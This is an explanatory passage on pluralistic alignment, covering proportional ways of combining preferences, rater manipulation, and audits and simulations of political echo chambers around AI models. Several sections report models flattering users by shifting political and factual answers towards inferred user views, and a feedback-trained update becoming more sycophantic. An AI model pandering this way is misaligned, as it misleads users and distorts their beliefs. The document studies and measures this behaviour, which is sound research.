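
### Proportional shares from anonymous comparisons

A simpler proportional rule, which economists call random dictatorship, is to pick a person at random and follow their first choice. It would choose continuing 70% of the time and stopping 30% of the time. But the rule requires knowing people's first choices, and developers often have only anonymous comparisons between pairs of answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these comparisons don't contain enough information to apply the rule.

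The hospital example illustrates the problem. Suppose A's members all rank a review second, and so do B's. Continuing then beats each alternative by 70 to 30, and a review beats stopping by 70 to 30. But another population would produce the same results:

- 40% rank the options continue, review, stop.
- 30% rank them continue, stop, review.
- 30% rank them review, stop, continue.

Stopping is the first choice of 30% of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

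Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the largest share of people who could have each option as their first choice. People whose first choice is a review would pick it in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed the lowest share a review receives in any comparison. This gives upper limits of 0.7 for continuing, 0.3 for stopping and 0.3 for a review. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, gives probabilities of 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. B's first choice gets 77% of its proper share, and some probability goes to a review in case it is somebody's first choice.

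The method gives some probability to every option that is anyone's first choice, so it can't also guarantee a win to an option that beats every other in majority votes. With M possible answers, no method based on these comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all cases, which is 10% of its share when there are 20 answers.

Results in practice can be better than this. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. On average, each movie got at least 49% of the share its supporters were due, while standard preference tuning left some movies with nothing. But people preferred the proportional method's picks to random ones less often, 60% of the time compared with 78% for standard tuning.

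The gains were less consistent when tuning a small Qwen model. On a dataset about writing style, the worst-served group got 50% of its due share, up from 38% with direct preference optimization. On a dataset about expertise, the figure rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers in both tests.

### Gaining influence by exaggerating

All these schemes depend on what communities report about themselves, and a community may do better by exaggerating. Suppose the hospital uses population weights, which give B 30%, and B lowers its model's probability of continuing from 0.02 to 0.0001, adding the difference to stopping. The linear mixture barely changes, with continuing falling from 0.496 to 0.490. In the geometric mixture, continuing falls from 0.42 to 0.13, and a review rises from 0.48 to 0.72. B has overcome the majority's larger weight by exaggerating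 its objection to continuing.

A can retaliate by doing the same to stopping, and a review then gets 0.84. In the linear mixture, B can exaggerate differently, by putting all its probability on stopping, which raises that option from 0.224 to 0.314. If A also puts everything on its favorite, the result is 0.7 for continuing, 0.3 for stopping and nothing for a review. Exaggeration therefore moves the linear mixture away from compromise, while it moves the other mixture towards it. But a community can never control more of the linear mixture than its own weight.

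Proportional methods can also reward dishonesty. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, B could pretend to rank a review last. A review would then lose every comparison with continuing, and stopping would rise from 0.23 to 0.30. Their theorem shows that B can't raise it further by lying. More generally, a group with population share w can't raise its favorite above (w + 1)/2. In the movie test, the average gain from manipulation was 0.061 with standard tuning and 0.0009 with a version of their method that slightly favors popular options.

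Protecting whoever is worst off gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example that also works for two care plans. The first plan scores 0.5 for comfort and 0.5 for extra time, and the second scores 0.75 for comfort and 0 for extra time. One rater cares only about comfort, while the other gives comfort and extra time a weight of one half each.

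| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First rater, claiming that extra time is bad | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If both raters are honest, the first plan wins because its lowest score is 0.5. If the first rater claims to dislike extra time as much as they like comfort, the first plan's lowest score falls to 0 and the second plan wins. The lie raises the first rater's true satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second rater's to 0.375.

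### What honest reporting costs

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method of preference learning will in some cases achieve only about 1/k of the best possible average reward. Their proof relies on a theorem from voting theory that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one person's choice, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

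Suppose ten people each have a different favorite answer, but all like the same second choice almost as much. The second choice would satisfy everyone, while any one person's favorite would satisfy only that person. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but it would never pick the second choice because it always follows the favorite of one randomly chosen person. In the hospital example, it would never choose a review, however much both communities liked one.

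Accepting manipulation can be worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when a method maximizes total reward, a single dishonest rater can ruin the outcome by claiming to care intensely about a quality that nobody really values.

One proposed method replaces the average of raters' weights with the median. Suppose three people give comfort weights of 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4 and the median is 2. If the third person claims a weight of 900, the average rises to 301 but the median stays at 2. The method estimates each rater's weights from comparisons, takes the median for each quality, and allows for errors in the estimates. Some incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. This guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known qualities and that the system can adjust each quality independently.

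The median has a serious drawback for minorities. Suppose community A is 70% of the population and B is 30%. If all of A's members give a quality a weight of 1 and all of B's give it −3, the median is 1 and B has no influence. The average is −0.2, so the choice with the highest average reward would be the one B prefers. The paper's argument that the method approaches the best average result assumes that the median and the average are nearly equal in a large group. This is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when the population is split like this.

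Another approach is to charge for influence. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction for advertisers who want to shape the same text, such as an airline and a resort that share an advertisement for a Hawaii vacation. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a bid. The auction mixes the models' probabilities for the next token, weighting each model by its advertiser's share of the total bids.

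With the linear mixture, raising a bid always moves the probabilities towards those of the bidder's own model, but with the geometric mixture it can move some of them away. Suppose two models both give one word a probability of 0.5 but disagree about the other words. With equal bids, the geometric mixture could give that word a probability of 0.56, which is more than either bidder wants. A bidder who raises its bid from zero would at first be paying to move the word's probability away from the 0.5 it prefers.

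For the linear mixture, Dütting and colleagues add a payment rule in which a bidder pays only the smallest bid that would have changed the token. Suppose one bidder always wants "continue" and bids 2, while a rival always wants "stop" and bids 3. The probability of "continue" is then 2/5. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "continue" if the number is below that probability. If it draws 0.25, the first bidder pays 1, because a bid of 1 would have been just enough. If it draws 0.5, the program writes "stop" and the first bidder pays nothing.

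This discourages manipulation through bids, but the auction assumes that each bidder's model is genuine. Dütting and colleagues think bidders could hardly know how to distort a model's probabilities to their advantage. That may be true of an advertisement's wording, but distortion could be easy when there are only a few clear options, as in the ventilator example. The auction also gives more influence to communities that can pay more, which may be acceptable for advertisers but not for patients whose lives depend on the hospital's rule.

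Some researchers instead train neural networks to run auctions or votes, with a penalty whenever someone could have gained by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that honesty learned this way is fragile. During training, a program searches for the most profitable lie, and if it misses, the system appears safe until a real participant finds that lie.

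## Whether borrowed models create echo chambers

Communities have a reason to exaggerate their views only when they must share one answer. Giving each user advice from a model borrowed from their own community removes that reason, but users may then hear only what they already believe. The political economist Andrew Hall raises this worry in an article by Stanford's Graduate School of Business. Hall sees the appeal of offering several models with different political views, because no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. But Hall asks whether an AI chosen for its values is good for people if it "only tells you things you already believe".

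In an echo chamber, people mostly hear views like their own and become more attached to them as a result. Borrowed models would create one if models gave different answers to people with different politics, people ended up with models that agreed with them, and the answers changed what people believed. Researchers have tested all three conditions, but mostly separately, and mostly with commercial assistants or ordinary models instructed to take a side.

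### One assistant, different answers

Using a single assistant for everyone instead of community models avoids echo chambers only if the assistant treats everyone alike. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in April 2026. They took the 500 multiple-choice Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and measured which party's answers each model came closer to. Some prompts contained only the question. Others began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". In a follow-up with the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

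| | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

One sentence moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican side on most questions. The progressive sentence moved them much less, partly because they were already so close to Democrats. The models also seem to have treated an unidentified user as someone who wanted a Democratic answer. When the researchers asked the models who the user probably was, 94% of replies described a researcher, pollster or academic.

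Telling users what they seem to want to hear is called sycophancy. The models might instead have read the sentence as an instruction to answer as a conservative would, which would be ordinary steerable pluralism. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this fully explains the result, because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right. That argument is weak, since those models had the most room to move. Their better argument is that the models named a wanted answer even when nothing in the prompt could count as an instruction. The conservative user also asked for the model's view, not a conservative's.

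Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used scripted users who revealed their opinions gradually, as people usually do in ordinary chats, instead of naming their party at the start. The preregistered experiment covered six systems, five topics and 7,500 conversations. On abortion, the five kinds of user ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. After seven messages, the user asked whether abortion should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

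GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply took a position, and scored the positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that only described both sides counted as a refusal. Both judges were also among the systems tested, but the main results held with either judge alone. The table shows how often each system refused, and the lowest and highest average scores its replies received across kinds of user.

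| | Refusals | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | – | – |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | – |

Every system that took positions moved towards the user's views, although for all but GPT-5.5 this finding rests on the small share of replies that weren't refusals. Claude differed mainly in whom it answered, taking a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its replies to everyone else. Even Gemma, which always refused the direct question, had leaned towards strongly liberal users earlier in the conversation. An audit that records only an average position would miss most of this, because a system whose replies match each side's views can have the same average as one that always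 refuses.

How much the systems adapted to the user depended heavily on the topic. All six sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can adapt, and their restraint on abortion reflects how developers built them. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position regardless of the user. Grok accommodated climate skeptics the most. It also varied its answers about gun control among users who had revealed only their views on abortion.

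*AI Pandering* (2026) suggests that assistants adapt to users on questions of fact as well as value, which could do more harm than adapting on value alone. Its audit of ChatGPT and Grok used language models to play users with different politics, in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Both systems moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and they expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

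### What an assistant remembers

In those audits, users revealed their politics during the conversation. Commercial assistants can also use information saved from earlier conversations. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how a single sentence of saved memory affects which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model had the same ten search results, so any consistent difference in citations came from the memory.

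A memory that the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect. The publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33–39 more answers out of every 100. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three sources politically to the right, by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat had no clear effect, perhaps because the sources leaned left to begin with. A memory that the user kept a houseplant, which Hagar included as a check, also had no clear effect.

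Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. Each set of search results included one article that made a false or conspiratorial claim, and this memory raised the share of answers citing that article by 6.3 percentage points. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited them. A model can cite an article to rebut it, so the increase does not show that the answers endorsed the claims.

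The effect of memory was much smaller in people's own ChatGPT accounts. In the last days before the midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2026) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* A browser extension sent each question through the user's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary by chance.

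Two AI judges rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from favoring Democrats to favoring Republicans. Turning on ChatGPT's memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale. The shift may be small because real accounts seldom contain a memory as blunt as "the user identifies as a Republican". ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources.

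These figures are preliminary, and they may understate personalization because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But they are the best evidence about what ordinary users receive, because they come from real accounts. Together with the other audits, they show that assistants answer differently by user. The difference can range from a reversed answer to a slant nobody would notice, depending on how obvious the user's politics are.

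### Do people choose models that agree with them?

An assistant that adapts to its user creates agreement without the user choosing it. With several models available, people could also seek out agreement. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, run by most of the same team. Participants judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use when accurate answers earned them money. Some saw the systems' real names, while others saw neutral labels.

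Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, and Republicans were more likely to choose Grok. The partisan gap grew from 10.3 percentage points in the first task to 19.9 points in the later one, even though participants were now paid for accuracy. People may believe that a system that shares their politics is more accurate, or they may have formed firmer preferences after seeing more answers. If there were only two systems and the parties' preferences were mirror images, a 19.9-point gap would mean that about 60% of each party chose the system it favored and 40% chose the other. The gap is clear evidence of political sorting, but in this example most of the two parties' choices would still overlap.

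Participants also returned to a previously preferred system 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked among four at random. Figures in the paper imply that the rate was about 77% with real names and 65% with neutral labels, so brand loyalty explains only part of these repeat choices. Some people may have found one system's answers better.

People divide much more sharply along political lines when they can see a model's politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to convey left-leaning principles, and the other was restricted to right-leaning outlets and instructed to convey right-leaning principles. In one of their two experiments, 293 Americans chose which chatbot to use after seeing examples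 of each one's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

| | Chose the left-leaning chatbot | Chose the right-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

The gap between liberals and conservatives is 53 points, more than twice the largest gap in the other experiment. Choosing from a menu of community models with names such as "Catholic" or "progressive" would probably be more like this choice than like choosing between Claude and Grok. But people also wanted things other than agreement. More than a third of conservatives and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they considered its sources more reliable.

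### Whether people would rather have neutral answers

If most people wanted neutrality, a well-made neutral model could keep them using the same model. The largest relevant survey, by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans about 24 models' answers on 30 political topics, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Participants compared anonymized answers side by side, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so brand names could not influence them. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

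The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, participants saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This could mean that Republicans prefer neutrality or that they prefer agreement, because if an answer leans left, making it neutral also brings it closer to their views. Democrats provide a better test because a neutral answer would agree with them less, but the rise in interest that the researchers report was among Republicans.

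*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) gives more reason for hope, concluding that a model can keep the trust of people who disagree with one another. In the study, 7,434 people gave 208,152 evaluations of models' answers to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. Approval fell, however, when the prompt itself was politically charged. People can also approve of a balanced answer and still prefer one that takes their side.

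*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 Americans each discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers presented the chatbot as a Democrat or a Republican, and made it agree or disagree with the participant's position. People were most satisfied when the chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.28 points lower when the chatbot belonged to the other party and agreed, and 0.80 lower when it belonged to their own party and disagreed. People therefore seem to value agreement more than a shared party.

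These findings make political sorting likely where several models compete openly. But participants in these experiments chose from a few options with little at stake. In everyday life, people often use whichever assistant is free, already on their phone or supplied by their employer, and a slight preference for one that agrees with them may not outweigh that convenience.

### Trust moves even when the chatbot is wrong

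Echo chambers also require people to believe what the models tell them. He and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after discussing each one with a chatbot. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 people used the one they had chosen. The table shows the average change in trust.

| | Both chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
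|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, it worsened people's judgments about as much as a correct verdict improved them. People resisted somewhat more when it called a false headline true, but on average they still moved toward believing it.

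Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference. When people used both chatbots, their trust in a true headline rose slightly less if the headline favored the other side and the chatbot seemed politically distant from them. He et al. found no such pattern for false headlines. The second experiment was a weak test of political match because most participants had chosen a chatbot that agreed with them.

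Conservatives who heard from the left-leaning chatbot mostly believed it, which counts against one version of the echo-chamber worry, that people dismiss anything from the other side. But this openness also makes a community model's errors dangerous, because its users are likely to believe them too. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labeled 88–91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80–86%, so people who chose different chatbots also got different amounts of bad information.

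Both chatbots were probably more accurate than an ordinary community model would be. They could search the web, and they had instructions to cite a fact-checking organization where possible. A model tuned on a community's forum posts would have no such requirement and could repeat false claims that were common there.

### Agreement as reinforcement

A model that agrees with people may push them further in the direction they already lean, creating an echo chamber. Influence alone does not have this effect, since a model that argues against its users could change their minds and bring communities closer together.

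An older experiment at the University of Washington allows a comparison between the two. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans to talk to GPT-3.5. Some talked to a version with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, and others talked to a neutral version. In the first task, participants gave their opinions before and after the conversation on little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to support.

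The table shows how each biased version changed opinions compared with the neutral one. Positive numbers are shifts in a conservative direction. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.98 means the odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative-backed topic | −0.85* | +0.98* |
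| Republicans, conservative-backed topic | −0.79* | +0.19 |
| Democrats, liberal-backed topic | +0.01 | +1.44* |
| Republicans, liberal-backed topic | +0.20 | +1.42* |

A version that shared the participant's politics had a clear effect in two of four cases. The liberal version made Democrats less favorable to the conservative-backed topic, and the conservative version made Republicans less favorable to the liberal-backed one. Neither version increased participants' support for topics their own side tends to back. On conservative-backed topics, Republicans may already have agreed too strongly to move further. On liberal-backed topics, the neutral version had already moved people in a liberal direction, which left little room for the liberal version to move them further.

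In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Allocations changed most, on average, when the model's political leaning was opposed to the participant's. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6 points.

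When the model shared their politics, participants from both parties made significantly different changes to all four parts of the budget than participants did with the neutral version. This is the most direct evidence that a like-minded model can reinforce people's leanings. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced as much as those who did not, but people who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less affected.

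However, the model had hidden instructions to take a particular side, so its bias was probably far stronger than the bias Princeton's researchers measured in real accounts. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions immediately after a single conversation, and the topics were obscure. People are probably harder to persuade on questions they have thought about for years.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues let participants choose an issue that mattered to them, and found that talking to an agreeing chatbot from their own party did not make their positions more extreme than talking to any of the other chatbots. The chatbots did change how people saw the two parties. Before the conversation, participants felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, on a 100-point scale. Compared with people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them, this gap fell 3.1 points more among those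 whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them, and 5.3 points more among those whose chatbot was from the other party and agreed with them.

Because everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, the comparison cannot show whether the agreeing chatbot made people more hostile to the other party or just failed to make them less hostile. When the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences had disappeared. If the effect of a single surprising conversation fades within weeks, the effect of a single agreeable one might too. A community model that somebody consulted every day could have a more lasting effect, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

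In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) mathematically model an AI adviser that balances accuracy against pleasing the person it advises. They conclude that flattering advice distorts beliefs most when what a person would like to be true differs from what they currently believe. Someone who already believes what they would like to be true is at less risk, so the people most at risk may not be those who already hold their community's beliefs. People who know that the adviser flatters them can correct for the bias, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts.

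Egorov and Sonin discuss political advice, but the woman at the bedside is in a similar position. She hopes her father will recover but believes the doctors who say he won't. A model trained only to please her could do more harm by encouraging that hope than by repeating a moral view she already holds.

### What a pool of community models would change

None of these studies tested a pool of community models. They used commercial assistants or general models with added instructions, and in the experiments on belief, the researchers usually decided what the model would argue. The evidence therefore supports separate predictions about a pool, some of which conflict.

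Community models would give different answers by design, but ordinary assistants already adapt to their users, so the fair comparison is with those assistants rather than a hypothetical neutral one. A clearly named community model at least shows users whose values it reflects, and they can ask another community's model the same question. Users of a sycophantic assistant cannot see that someone else got a different answer. Still, this openness may not protect people much, because noticing the bias made no difference in Fisher and colleagues' experiment.

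A pool of models might not remove sycophancy. A model tuned on a community's texts could still adapt to each user unless developers train it not to. Törnberg and colleagues warn that people could first choose a congenial model and then get answers tailored further to their politics. If each model also learned from its own audience, the models could diverge.

Automatic routing could separate people by politics more completely than their own choices would. When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, 11% of liberals and 36% of conservatives ended up with one from the other side. A router that matched users to models by their declared politics would reduce both figures to zero. A router that inferred users' politics from past conversations could separate them without their knowledge.

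The other ways of combining models are less likely to create echo chambers. A general model that reads several communities' comments can include opposing views in one reply, although Modular Pluralism's replies reflected only about half of the comments. A blend gives everyone the same answer if everyone uses the same weights, but it becomes a form of routing if users can give their own community nearly all the weight.

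A developer who prefers routing could show which community's model wrote an answer and offer a second answer from another community's model. Results from He and colleagues suggest that many people would believe accurate information from the second model. Results from Kim, Seckin and colleagues suggest that they would enjoy it less, so a system trained to maximize user satisfaction might learn to stop offering the second answer.

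Any test of a pool should also separate values from facts. Suppose the first community's model tells the woman that a life is not hers to end. If she asked for her tradition's guidance, she wanted to hear a view she shares, so calling the answer an echo chamber would miss the point of her request. Now suppose the model adds that patients like her father often recover. She is likely to believe this medical claim, and the second community's model should give her the same odds. A developer can check this before anyone uses the system by asking every community model the same factual questions and comparing the answers.

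Finding out whether the pool of models makes people more extreme would take a longer experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to their own community's model, to another community's model, to combined replies from several models, or to an ordinary assistant, and measure their beliefs over months of normal use. The ordinary assistant is a necessary comparison because people who never use a community model may already be hearing their own views repeated.

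## How user feedback drives community models apart

Models in a pool may be retrained while people use them, which complicates any long experiment. Companies already train on their users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model at Meta that predicts which answers will get a "Love" reaction. Tuning partly on its scores raised the number of these reactions by 28% in live tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes choosing training examples by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, and later concluded that this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic.

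Törnberg and colleagues argue that such training could drive models apart politically. A model that leans slightly left would attract slightly more left-leaning users, whose feedback would move it further left, attracting even more of them. They call this the centrifugal alignment spiral. It can happen only if people's politics affect which model they choose, feedback from different audiences changes models in lasting ways, and users respond to those changes. The team's earlier model-choice experiment supports the first condition, and a tuning experiment tests the second.

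### Two copies with opposite audiences

The researchers took two identical copies of a model and 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. The model wrote eight answers to each question. For one copy, 50 simulated users, about 90% of them Democrats and 10% Republicans, each picked the answer most popular in their own party and rejected the least popular. The other copy had the same questions and answers, but about 90% of its simulated users were Republicans. The researchers then used direct preference optimization on these choices to tune a low-rank adapter for each copy.

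Both copies then answered 160 new questions with large partisan gaps, with no information about who was asking. The table shows how often their answers differed. The first row averages five runs, and the second comes from a matched comparison of training strengths.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger training | 40.9% | 12.1% | 20.6% |
| Gentler training | 3.1% | 3.8% | – |

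In every run of the stronger training, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. For any one model, this would happen by chance in all five runs only once in 32 times. But many of the differences weren't partisan. If each answer's score is its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans, figures in the paper imply that the copies' average scores differed by only about 2–5 points after stronger training and about one point after gentler training.

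The gentler training went through the data once instead of twice, with a learning rate a third as high. The copies then disagreed on only five or six of the 160 questions, so the effect depends heavily on the developer's training settings.

The simulated feedback was also much more partisan than real feedback would be. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement. In a real audience that is 90% Democratic, 58% would agree, compared with 42% in one that is 90% Republican. But every simulated user gives their party's most popular answer, so the figures become 90% and 10%, and the gap grows from 16 points to 80. Törnberg and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether the effect exists, not how large it is today.

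Real ratings have produced smaller differences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then tuned seven open models on different groups' ratings. Versions tuned on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. The test did not measure political positions, which might shift more.

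### Changes on topics without feedback

Feedback on one subject can also change a model's answers on another. Törnberg and colleagues removed all questions in one area, such as economic policy, from the training data, then tested the copies on that area. Averaged over four areas, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions with one prompt format and 33.7% with another, and most of the partisan gap remained. The effect was less consistent with the other models. Mistral's copies showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction of GPT-OSS's differences varied.

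Other research suggests that such changes need not follow party lines. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tuned a model to prefer either coastal or Southern sports teams, expecting the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern version more conservative. Both versions gave political answers that were well away from the original model's but usually similar to each other. Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover between the two qualities they tested, emotional awareness and toxicity. Tuning on one political group's ratings of emotional awareness instead of the other's made no clear difference to toxicity.

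The safest course for a developer is to test for spillover after every update. If the first community's model learns from reactions to its advice about grief, for example, the developer should also recheck its answers about ventilators.

### A simulated market of four models

To study repeated rounds of choice and training, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half of the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start close to 0. Each of the 100 rounds has three steps:

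1. Every user picks a model. The chance of picking a given model is proportional to e^(−α × distance), where distance is how far the model is from the user and α is how much users care about political fit.
2. Every user gives feedback equal to their own position plus some random noise.
3. Every model moves towards the average feedback from its own users, f, while a second force pulls it back towards the center:

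new position = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here z is the model's current position and η is how strongly it responds to feedback. The pull towards the center, λ, represents regularization, like the penalty that keeps a tuned model near its reference model. In the main simulation, α is 4, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

A simpler case shows how the spiral starts. Suppose there are two models, at −0.1 and 0.1, and every user is at −0.4 or 0.4. A left-wing user is 0.3 from the left model and 0.5 from the right model, and picks the left one 69% of the time. The left model's users therefore average about −0.15, and their feedback moves it to about −0.102. This tiny shift makes the next round's audiences slightly more one-sided. The models eventually settle at about −0.26 and 0.26.

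The four models in the full simulation also moved apart and mostly kept their original order from left to right. Small accidental differences were enough to cause this, without any developer choosing a political position.

The researchers then changed one part of the simulation at a time. Randomly shuffling the feedback among users before the models learned from it removed most of the separation, even though users still chose models by their politics. Giving every model the average feedback of all users had a similar effect. Raising λ to 0.05 reduced the separation, while making users more likely to return to their previous model increased it. Political sorting therefore drives the models apart only if each model learns from its own audience.

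Even then, the spiral may not start. In the simpler case, two models that begin close together separate only if

α > (1 + λ/η) / 0.4

which is 3 with the main settings. If α is lower, the audiences are too mixed to overcome the pull towards the center, and the models move back together. Raising λ to 0.05 raises the threshold to 5. Lowering η to 0.018, about what the researchers estimate for gentler training, raises it to 3.9. The full simulation shows the same pattern, with a spiral more likely when models respond strongly to feedback and less likely when regularization is strong.

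It is unclear whether real users are above the threshold, because nobody measured how far apart the competing models seemed to participants in the model-choice experiment. The larger partisan gap in that experiment, 19.9 points, implies an α of about 4 if the two models seemed 0.1 apart on this scale, but only about 2 if they seemed 0.2 apart. The main simulation uses the higher value, but the experiment is also consistent with there being no spiral.

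The third condition, that users sort themselves in response to the differences this training creates, is also untested. Participants in the choice experiment picked between existing commercial systems, not tuned copies of one model. Users might not notice that two copies disagree on some survey questions. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which people choose between the tuned copies without knowing which is which.

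### When users change too

Users' positions never change in the simulation, so feedback cannot push a model past the average position of its own audience. In reality, a model could move further because preference tuning can exaggerate a majority view, as in the 60/40 example about direct answers, and because users' positions may shift along with their model's.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model how users and an AI system could make each other confident in a false belief. Suppose members of a community each estimate how often patients like the woman's father recover. Their model learns from these estimates and reports a combined figure. Each member treats the figure as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinion. The model then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle continues. In the researchers' equations, the group never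 settles on the truth, however much evidence its members collect, if

number of users × model's trust in each user × each user's trust in the model > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the product of the three numbers is 4. Dividing the users among ten separate models would reduce it to a seemingly safe 0.4 if trust stayed the same. But a model for ten people would probably learn more from each of them, and if it gave each person ten times as much weight, the product would be 4 again. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing models only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

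A study of WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, found mixed evidence that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages declined. The trend in variety turned downward after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety rose among users of GPT-3.5, and only two of six analyses that followed individual users found a statistically significant drop. The subjects people raise with a chatbot are also an indirect measure of what they believe.

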